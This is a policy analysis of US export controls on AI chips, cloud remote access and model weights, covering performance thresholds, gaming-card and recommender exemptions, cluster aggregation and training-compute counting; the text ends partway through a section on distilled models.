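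A huge number of ordinary products meet the 16/14 nm or non-planar test, including most modern phone and PC processors and the controllers in solid-state drives, as TrendForce notes. Most have fewer than 30 billion transistors and come from trusted packaging companies, so they should not need a licence. The government expected the 2025 rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* (2025). That estimate predates the 2026 changes, which will probably add to the burden on small designers in the affected countries.

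The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that they are unlikely to be useful for AI training. That is usually true, but at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip would need only about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, which is enough for 3A090.a if its performance density is also high. The association's fallback proposal would mostly solve this problem by exempting such chips only if they lacked HBM and fast connections to other dies.

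Some of its other objections are stronger. Foundries often print small batches of prototypes for several customers on one shared wafer, usually a few hundred dies of each design. The association suggested exempting up to 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. This would work like the quantity thresholds for chemicals, and a few hundred small chips would contribute little to training a large model.

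The association also pointed out that a foundry needs the packaging company's confirmation before it ships the wafer, when there is no finished package to examine. It asked officials to exclude "dummy" transistors from the transistor count, which do no computing and only keep the manufacturing process even. The rule doesn't mention them, so two engineers could count the same chip differently.

Mature factories raise a different problem. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that consumer electronics brought in 44 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and industrial and automotive chips another 17 per cent. The AI boom has also increased demand for simpler products. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive credited part of the record third quarter to power,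 specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. Manufacturers typically make these chips on older processes.

The node definition separates a company's advanced factories from its others fairly well, because it applies to the factory where advanced production takes place rather than to the whole company. SMIC's older factories fall outside it, although the Entity List separately restricts sales to SMIC. A factory that makes both 28 nm car chips and 14 nm processors is harder to classify. An exporter who knows about the 14 nm line has to treat the site as advanced, even if most of its output is for cars.

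Equipment is even harder to classify by use. Factories use immersion scanners to make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, and regulators cannot tell from a scanner's resolution or overlay which kind a buyer intends to make. A strict limit therefore keeps useful machines from factories that make older types of chips, while a loose one lets a buyer order a scanner for car chips and later use it to make AI processors.

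## Telling controlled items from ordinary commerce

A control list for goods with both ordinary and dangerous uses, such as immersion scanners, will inevitably cover some harmless trade. Whoever writes the list has to decide how much of that to accept and who will bear the burden.

A control rule can look narrow or broad depending on how one counts. Suppose dealers sell 10 million graphics cards a year, 5,000 of them end up in a military AI cluster, and a rule covers those 5,000 plus 1 per cent of the rest. Officials can correctly say that the rule leaves 99 per cent of ordinary sales alone, while exporters can correctly say that about 95 per cent of the cards it covers are harmless. The burden on sellers also depends on what they have to do for each covered item. A short notice to the government is much less onerous than a licence application that officials will probably refuse.

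### Gaming cards and the marketing test

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, in October 2022 for $1,599. It performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8 = 5,285, more than the A100's 4,992.

The 2022 definition did not cover the RTX 4090 because the card's only external connection carries about 64 GB/s, and the rule applied only at 600 GB/s or more. In October 2023 officials dropped the link-speed condition, which had kept gaming cards out. In its place they added a note to entry 3A090 that exempts chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The entry covers such chips at 4,800 or more, but exporters could use the same 25-day notification exception as for lower-tier chips. In April 2024 officials limited the notice requirement to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

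To avoid the notices, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D for China in December 2023, at the same yuan price as the original. The new card has 114 of the chip's processing blocks switched on instead of 128, so its TPP is 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707, about 2 per cent under the limit.

The table compares these cards with three others, using Nvidia's specifications. The RTX 4090, RTX 4090D and L20 share one die design, and the RTX 4070 and L4 share another.

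| Card | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Covered, notification exception available |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not covered |
| L20 | Data centres | 1,912 | 3.1 | Not covered |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,866 | 6.3 | Not covered |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | Covered, licence needed |

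Without the note, the RTX 4070, which cost $599 at launch, would be in the upper tier because its TPP is over 1,600 and its density is over 5.92. Ordinary gaming chips can be as dense as small data-centre chips, so they stay off the list mainly because of the marketing test. Oddly, the test also meant that a Chinese buyer could get a gaming card with about two and a half times the TPP of the L20, the data-centre card that Nvidia had cut down to comply with the same rule.

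Marketing has one quality of an objective parameter, since two people can read the same brochure without knowing anything about the buyer. Licence terms and hardware features also provide evidence of a product's intended use. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, and gaming cards have display sockets and bulky fans that fit badly in a server rack. However, the seller writes the brochure and can market the same chip for different uses. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server editions with the same chip and the same 96 gigabytes of memory, but only the workstation edition, which is not aimed at data centres, could qualify for the lighter treatment. The word "designed" is meant to stop a company from simply relabelling a server chip, but applying it requires a judgement about the company's intentions.

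The way a chip is marketed also doesn't determine how buyers use it after the sale. In late 2023 the press reported that Chinese workshops were taking the chips off RTX 4090s and mounting them on new boards with coolers suited to servers. With 24 gigabytes of memory and slow links, the rebuilt cards are fairly poor for training large models but useful for running smaller ones.

A physical test would be harder to manipulate, but finding one that works is difficult. A limit on link speed would exempt the L4 along with the RTX 4070, since neither has fast links. Requiring a display socket would only lead manufacturers to add one. The marketing test is tolerable mainly because the 4,800 ceiling restricts how much a manufacturer can gain from a false label. Even so, Nvidia designed to that ceiling again in January 2025. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, while its first version for China,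 the RTX 5090D, has 4,750. That August, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a model whose memory bandwidth was 1,344 GB/s, just below the 1,400 GB/s reported from the government's H20 letter.

### The exemption for recommender systems

In November 2026 officials distinguished between two uses of identical chips. The rule on remote access requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which product, song or video to show each user.

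The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the exempt category by example, citing systems like those of online retailers and social media companies, and reasons that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes commercial sense because a Chinese company with a shopping or video app abroad needs a great deal of computing near its users, and most of that work has no military value.

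Recommender systems would have been easier to recognise ten years ago. A traditional recommender uses collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the clicks and ratings of people with similar histories. It stores long tables of numbers for users and items, and it cannot write a sentence or a computer program. Companies now put general language models inside their recommenders. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Steele, 2026) describes how YouTube Music uses one to choose artists that a listener has not yet discovered and to write a short reason for each suggestion. In large online experiments, listeners explored more new music when they saw these explanations. The system prepares the suggestions in advance because running the model live would be too slow and expensive. This preparation is awkward for a regulator because it is much like any other batch of text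 generation.

A general model can also do the recommending itself. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 descriptions of products and a user's past reviews, without training it for the task. On six datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, it did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on roughly a million interactions, though the number needed to match it ranged from 300,000 to 10 million. A large social network has far more data than that, so it would not give up its existing system on this evidence, but combining the two methods gave the best results. A company that combines them will have a general-purpose model running in its recommender, and the same weights could serve a chatbot or help write malicious code.

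The exemption therefore depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it is not clear who can check this. The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them. Ownership shows whether a customer is Chinese but not what it computes. The use can also change after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies when a data centre moves from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the operator took no part in the original export. A customer would presumably trigger the control, without moving any hardware, by switching its rented chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

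Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for billing. Classifiers using such measurements have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the method on users who disguise their work. Detecting AI training also does not distinguish controlled uses from ordinary commerce, which includes training recommender systems.

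Suppose a classifier could correctly identify 95 per cent of recommenders and 95 per cent of language models, which is a generous assumption. If 20 of 1,000 declared recommender jobs were really training language models, it would flag 19 of them, along with 49 jobs that had been declared correctly. More than two-thirds of the resulting investigations would involve innocent customers.

Inspecting the jobs themselves would give better answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to classify a chip's work from power consumption alone when a capable state is trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples for comparison. An inspector could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. But retailers and social networks guard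 their ranking code closely and would probably resist both measures.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a physical restriction, which is to group perhaps 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer queries but would be of little use in a large training run. That might suit a recommendation system that only serves suggestions, but one that needs frequent retraining on new clicks would face the same restriction as a language model.

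Even with perfect checks, a company could move its recommender systems to rented chips in Malaysia and use the chips it already owns in China for something else. The exemption limits the uses of the foreign data centre, but it cannot stop the company from gaining computing capacity overall.

### Security software and the 2013 intrusion entry

An entry for hacking tools had already shown that a technical description can fit defenders' tools as well as attackers'. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls connected with "intrusion software". Governments worried about companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, whose products let police and intelligence services secretly take over phones and computers. Researchers had found such products being used against dissidents.

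To count as intrusion software, a program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because that would have made criminals of people with infected laptops.

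This definition fits attacks, but it also fits much of what defenders do. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do, and the testers use tools that defeat protections and run outside instructions. A researcher who discovers a flaw often proves it to the manufacturer by writing a small program that exploits it. Explaining in detail how that program works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

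In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the entry into US law and require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. Items with certain advanced capabilities, including support for attacks on flaws unknown to the manufacturer, would have faced a presumption of denial. The agency received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences for its security work. Because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, an American firm could have needed a licence before its own engineers discussed a flaw with each other.

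The agency withdrew the proposal to rewrite it, and in 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the entry itself. Other members had already adopted the original text. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a 2015 phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers won prizes for reporting flaws, because it was legally difficult to take the results out of Japan. The same text did less to restrain the companies it was meant to control. In 2015 Italy gave Hacking Team a broad licence to export to dozens of countries, then revoked it the following year.

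In December 2017 the members agreed on three repairs:

- the controls on equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than operating or communicating with it;
- the technology controls no longer applied to reporting vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents;
- the software controls no longer covered products limited to basic updates and upgrades.

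The first change made the technical description more precise. The exemption for reporting and incident response depends on purpose, because the exploit a researcher sends to a manufacturer may be identical to the one a criminal sells. The United States adopted the revised entry in a rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. The rule also created a licence exception for most legitimate cybersecurity exports.

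Officials could have found much of the problem earlier by testing the draft against what security companies send abroad in an ordinary week. The definition was reasonably objective but still separated surveillance companies from researchers poorly, which shows that precise wording does not guarantee a narrow control.

### Small models on ordinary hardware

Gaming cards and security tools could be defined better, but there may be no useful compute limit for the misuse of small AI models. In *Small Models, Big Threats*, Prateek Puri (2026) examined the benchmark results of more than 5,000 language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that the size a model needed to reach a competitive score had fallen by more than a factor of ten in a year.

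Puri simulated the computing needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including networks of disinformation accounts, sexual extortion and fraud with cloned voices. Nearly all could run on consumer hardware, so a compute limit low enough to stop them would also disrupt academic and business use.

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. The RTX 4070, a $599 gaming card, has 12 gigabytes of memory and can read about 504 gigabytes per second. By a rough calculation, it could run the model at up to 126 tokens a second. That is nearly 11 million tokens a day, or more than 200,000 social media posts of 50 tokens each. A limit that prevented people from generating posts at this rate would have to cover the gaming card, and so would also cover the computers of students, architects and small software firms.

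The simulation shows that the hardware is sufficient, but to succeed, the campaigns would also need accounts that the platforms fail to delete and victims who fall for the messages. Those requirements are better places to intervene, because ordinary users do not need thousands of fake accounts. Compute limits make more sense for activities that require more hardware than any ordinary buyer wants, such as training the largest models.

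### What chip controls cost

The best figures on commercial cost come from companies and share prices, but neither source isolates the cost of a list entry. After the US government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter, when its total revenue was $46.7 billion. The lost-sales figures are Nvidia's own estimates, and they reflect a restriction imposed by letter rather than by a list entry.

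In a 2024 study of US export controls, Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at a wider group of companies, American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls. These suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, relative to what the market's general movement would predict. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

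The study is limited as evidence about 3A090 because it concerns restrictions on named customers, which may affect a supplier's sales of many products at once, and because share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual losses. Its finding that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not targeted is directly relevant to over-inclusion. The suppliers may have judged that checking each customer was not worth the trouble or the risk. Counting the items that a rule formally covers would miss these lost sales.

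Defenders of broad entries reply that licences and exceptions, rather than the list entry, decide who bears the burden. This is largely right. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for Nvidia to sell the H200 to China while the chip stayed in the same entry. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre in certain countries can also undergo a security review in advance, after which American exporters can ship to it under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences.

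According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. If a Singaporean hospital network and the local branch of an American bank ordered the same servers, only the hospital network would have to wait for permission.

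Exceptions work less well for exporters that cannot afford lawyers. Somebody has to read an exception, decide whether it applies and keep records in case officials disagree. A company the size of Nvidia can do this easily, but an independent security researcher may stop sending reports abroad instead. Exceptions are also easier to withdraw than control list entries are to rewrite, so a buyer planning a data centre for the next five years can't rely on them.

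Lost sales can also be hard to attribute. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, citing Reuters, reports that about ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy Nvidia's H200 but had received none, because Chinese officials were discouraging the purchases to support domestic chipmakers. An estimate that attributed all of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales to US controls would therefore include sales lost to Chinese government pressure.

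## Counting chips together: clusters and cloud access

Entry 3A090 classifies chips individually. An order for eight H100s, enough to adapt a small model, falls under the same entry as an order for 80,000, enough to train one of the largest. Companies can also combine chips that fall outside the entry, so one that cannot get H100s can buy several times as many H20s instead.

Renting chips is a separate problem because export controls apply when goods move. A developer in Shanghai who rents H100s in the Malaysian state of Johor sends training data there and gets a finished model back, but the chips don't move. Until November 2026, an exporter needed a US licence to ship even one H100 to a Chinese company's own data centre in Johor, yet the same company could rent thousands from a Singaporean owner nearby without anyone needing a licence.

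### The quantity limits of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first broad American attempt to limit total exports of advanced chips. It came out five days before the Biden administration left office. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Britain, could buy the chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained closed to these exports. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, faced quantity limits measured in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the controlled chips involved.

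| Provision | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment that required advance notice | 3.2 million or more | 202 |
| Small-order exception, per recipient per year | Up to 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country allotment, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 49,900 |
| Allotment for a country with a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | About 99,800 |
| Approved company's allotment in one country, after two years | About 5.1 billion | About 320,000 |

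A Polish university that wanted 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, could use the small-order exception, and the chips would not count against Poland's import allotment. A Polish cloud company that wanted 5,000 would need a licence, and its order would use up a tenth of the country's three-year allotment.

The cloud company could instead become a "national validated end user" by meeting security and reporting conditions. These companies had their own cumulative limits, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. In its answers to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that chips bought under a licence counted against the host country's allotment, while chips bought by a validated company did not. A country could therefore hold far more computing than its allotment. With two validated companies at their limits, Poland could have had about 690,000 H100s, nearly fourteen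 times its allotment.

The small-order exception had the same weakness as the thresholds for chemical factories. Thirty companies that each ordered 1,699 chips would together have slightly more than a country's allotment. India and Malta also had the same allotment, despite their difference in size.

Still, aggregate TPP has an advantage over a limit on each chip. Once a chip is on the list, a manufacturer gains nothing by making it 5 per cent slower, because the buyer can then have only 5 per cent more of them. But aggregate TPP, like TPP itself, leaves out memory and networking, which the American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), counts alongside computing as the backbone of AI systems. A thousand H100s spread across a hundred unconnected offices have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand in one cluster.

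The limits were never tested in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came eighteen months later.

### Renting was not exporting

The older American position on cloud computing dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network is not exporting anything. The customer receives the results of a calculation, but not the computer or, normally, the software. In 2011 the agency added that a provider makes no deemed export when its foreign administrators can see technical data that customers have generated, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.

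The agency reaffirmed its 2009 view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency took a similar view of software, allowing a company to let foreigners use a program on an American server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This was a sensible reading of a law about goods and technology, and it probably did little harm in 2009, when an engineer who rented a few servers for an afternoon got nothing like a supercomputer. By the 2020s a customer could rent an entire AI cluster for months, and Chinese companies barred from buying the best chips had an obvious reason to do so.

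A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. If it became law, officials could require a licence for renting remote access to controlled chips, including those in data centres inside the United States.

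The administration was meanwhile preparing its own rule, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August. The old opinions still partly apply. A provider that rents out computing time is still not exporting it, but whoever supplies the chips may now need a licence because of how the data centre will use them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

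The new end-use control applies when three conditions are met:

1. The items are chips in entry 3A090, computers containing them (entry 4A090), or certain related products, software and technology. Separate high-bandwidth memory is excluded.
2. The supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre serving companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to look.
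3. The data centre will provide those companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

Under the headquarters test, a subsidiary takes the nationality of its ultimate parent. A Malaysian company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai counts as Chinese, while an independent Malaysian company with a few Chinese shareholders does not. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Shanghai developer that rents chips through a Singaporean reseller is treated the same as one that rents them directly. The test is fairly easy to apply to a large listed company, but harder to apply to a start-up that has moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore and kept most of its engineers in Beijing.

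Chips in "linked data centers" also count toward the total, so an operator cannot stay below 12 million by spreading its chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A server manufacturer cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, because the control still applies to covered US chips when they are built into another machine.

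The control also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s for Thai hospitals and then lost the contract, it would need a licence before offering the chips to a Chinese developer.

Officials review applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that applied to most sales of advanced chips to China before 2026. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording leaves it unclear whether the service becomes illegal on that date or only puts later chip deliveries at risk. Morrison Foerster also consider the agency's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals open to challenge.

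The new control applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. An American manufacturer's sale of a chip to a data centre in Texas is none of these, so the control apparently doesn't stop that data centre from renting the chip to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control's target as "overseas data centers".

### What 12 million TPP buys

A cluster of 758 H100s or 334 B200s slightly exceeds the threshold. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the H100s would fill about 24 racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips of the B200's generation, has a TPP of about 2.88 million. A Chinese customer could therefore use four of these racks without triggering the control, but not five.

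To find out how much training this allows, divide the TPP by the bit length. At 16 bits:

- peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- 90 days: 7.776 million seconds
- training at 40 per cent of peak speed: 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ = about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Forty per cent is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. Training in 8-bit numbers could nearly double the total, and poor engineering could halve it. At 16 bits, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 386 days. The largest runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, so a developer who kept to the threshold could not match them in a practical amount of time.

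The developer could still train a good model. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for its V3 model, and 757 H100s could supply that in roughly five months. The threshold limits speed rather than total computing, so a customer can do more computing by running the chips for longer. It also allows a customer to serve many users at once, although the agency wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training. On the idealised figures given earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, 757 H100s could produce over 10 million tokens a second in total.

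By the standards of the cloud industry, though, 12 million TPP is small, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let any one buyer in most countries import each year without a licence. With servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt. According to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or roughly 200 megawatts each on average. A Chinese carmaker that runs design software and customer service for all of South-east Asia from one of these data centres could well exceed the threshold, and the exemption for recommender systems would not cover that work.

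The total also depends on the per-chip list. The new control would not cover a data centre equipped only with H20s, however many it had, because they are just below the 3A090 limits. About 5,070 H20s can do as much arithmetic per second as 758 H100s, and they have considerably more memory bandwidth.

### Splitting the work

Two Chinese customers who each rent 400 H100s in the same building use about 12.7 million TPP together. Whether their provider's supplier needs a licence depends on whether officials add up the computing power of unrelated customers. The agency's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers apart from the rest, which would make most sense if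 the customers are counted together. In that case, a provider's fifty small Chinese clients would exceed the limit by renting only 16 H100s each.

The definition works less well when one customer uses several providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It has 2,100 chips and 33 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold, but no single data centre provides more than 11.1 million. The suppliers in each country could ask the right questions and still find nothing wrong, because none of them can see the others' customer lists.

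Officials could instead count by customer, adding up all the computing that one corporate group rents anywhere. That total would better reflect how much computing a developer has, which is what matters. But someone would have to collect rental records from providers around the world, many of which have no American parent company and treat their customer lists as secret.

### Training across distant sites

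The three-country arrangement is useful only if the developer can use the chips together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the adjustments is 200 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site would have to send 160 gigabits per second, which requires expensive dedicated fibre.

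Newer methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combine them every 500 steps, the same 200 gigabytes can take 83 minutes to arrive, so the sites need a connection of only about 0.3 gigabits per second, which is slower than many offices have.

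In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. Other groups have since trained models several times larger over the internet. These runs show that the method works, but the 2024 run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of what the threshold allows in 90 days. The best evidence at large scale comes from companies with private networks. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. A Chinese developer using rented sites would fall between these cases, with more chips than the volunteers but worse connections than Google.

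Five sites with 750 H100s each would all be below the threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could together do about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Even if the distance between them reduced that by a fifth, they would reach 9 × 10²⁴, about four times what a single site could do.

The sites fit part of the definition of "linked data centers" because they share a job and hold copies of the same weights. But they may not balance workloads, since each does a fixed share, and only the customer's software connects them. If five separate companies own the sites, no operator has linked them. An official could argue that the customer has, but the control would still apply only if the supplier had knowledge of the link.

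Meanwhile, the definition fits an ordinary cloud company. Large providers connect their data centres so that customers' work can move elsewhere when one fails. A provider with 40 sites might rent out 20 H100s at each to unrelated Chinese firms. If those customers count together, the provider is over the limit with 800 chips, even though nobody is training a large model. The aggregation rule is thus likely to cover too much at big providers and to miss a customer who deliberately spreads a training run among small ones.

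This is the same problem that clusters posed in the 1990s, except that a customer who assembles 3,750 H100s must sign contracts with several data centres and pay them millions of dollars a month, which leaves records. An investigator could find the pattern in those records, but a technical threshold applied to each data centre will not reveal it.

### Reactions in Washington and South-east Asia

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted restrictions on remote use to match those on physical shipment. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. That surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

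John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). American law firms were more worried about how clients would comply. Morrison Foerster named the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

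The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that officials suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Megaspeed denies breaking US rules. On 24 November the United States put it and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centre operators to stop hosting or serving them. Listing these companies by name restricted them immediately, whereas the 12 million threshold could do so only after someone had measured Megaspeed's rentals.

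Malaysia has the most to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find finance. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen", because some operators had reserved half of their electricity for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous estimate, made within days of the rule, and others in the industry expected data centres with a broader range of customers to do better.

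The Malaysian government told operators to comply with the US AI chip rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, argued that clear rules would help investors but also planned to ask the US government how licensing worked for operators that serve third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar requests on behalf of companies.

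The United States has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia replied that it lacked the information to prevent it. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Johari complained that his officials had no proper records of who had bought the chips and asked the United States for the importers' names.

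## Listing model weights by training compute

A developer that trains a model on rented chips abroad can bring the weights home as a file. In January 2025 the United States put model weights on its control list for the first time, in entry 4E091 of the Diffusion Rule. The government never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Its drafters still had to settle questions that any later entry for weights would raise, such as what counts as training and what happens when a rival gives away a similar model.

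### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. Officials would presume approval for 18 allies and denial for all other destinations.

A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of the allies. They could keep controlled weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, provided the building met set security standards. The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) notes that these companies could also share weights with their permanent foreign employees without a licence.

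The entry did not restrict remote use. An American developer could run its best model in a secure Indian data centre and charge an Indian bank to use it. If the bank wanted its own copy of the weights, the licence application would face a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and no lower because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Goodman and colleagues had similarly based their lower bound on computers that buyers could get anyway. The Bureau based its case for controlling models above the threshold on a forecast by government experts that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities much easier.

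### Counting the operations

A technical note explained the count with a simple network of N parameters. To produce an output from one piece of data, the network multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. For D pieces of data:

training operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, each piece of data is a token. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

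Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if only the 37 billion are counted and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if all 671 billion are. Under the note, exporters were to count the operations that training requires, which suggests using the smaller parameter count, but the note's only worked example was a network that uses every parameter every time.

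Unlike TPP, the count of training operations ignored bit length. This is appropriate for measuring a model rather than hardware, because training at 8 bits can often produce nearly the same model as training at higher precision with the same number of operations.

The total included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting or selecting data. Officials added a special rule for synthetic data, meaning training data written by another model. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations used to write that data and, if that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it. If several unpublished models had written the data, only the one with the most training operations counted.

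### Distilled, merged and reinforced models

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Half of those tokens come from an unpublished teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The student's official total includes the teacher's operations, so it is just over 3 × 10²⁶, and the student is a controlled item even though it is small enough to run on a phone. If the teacher generates only 9 per cent of the tokens, its operations are not counted and the total is 4.8 × 10²³, more than 600 times lower.

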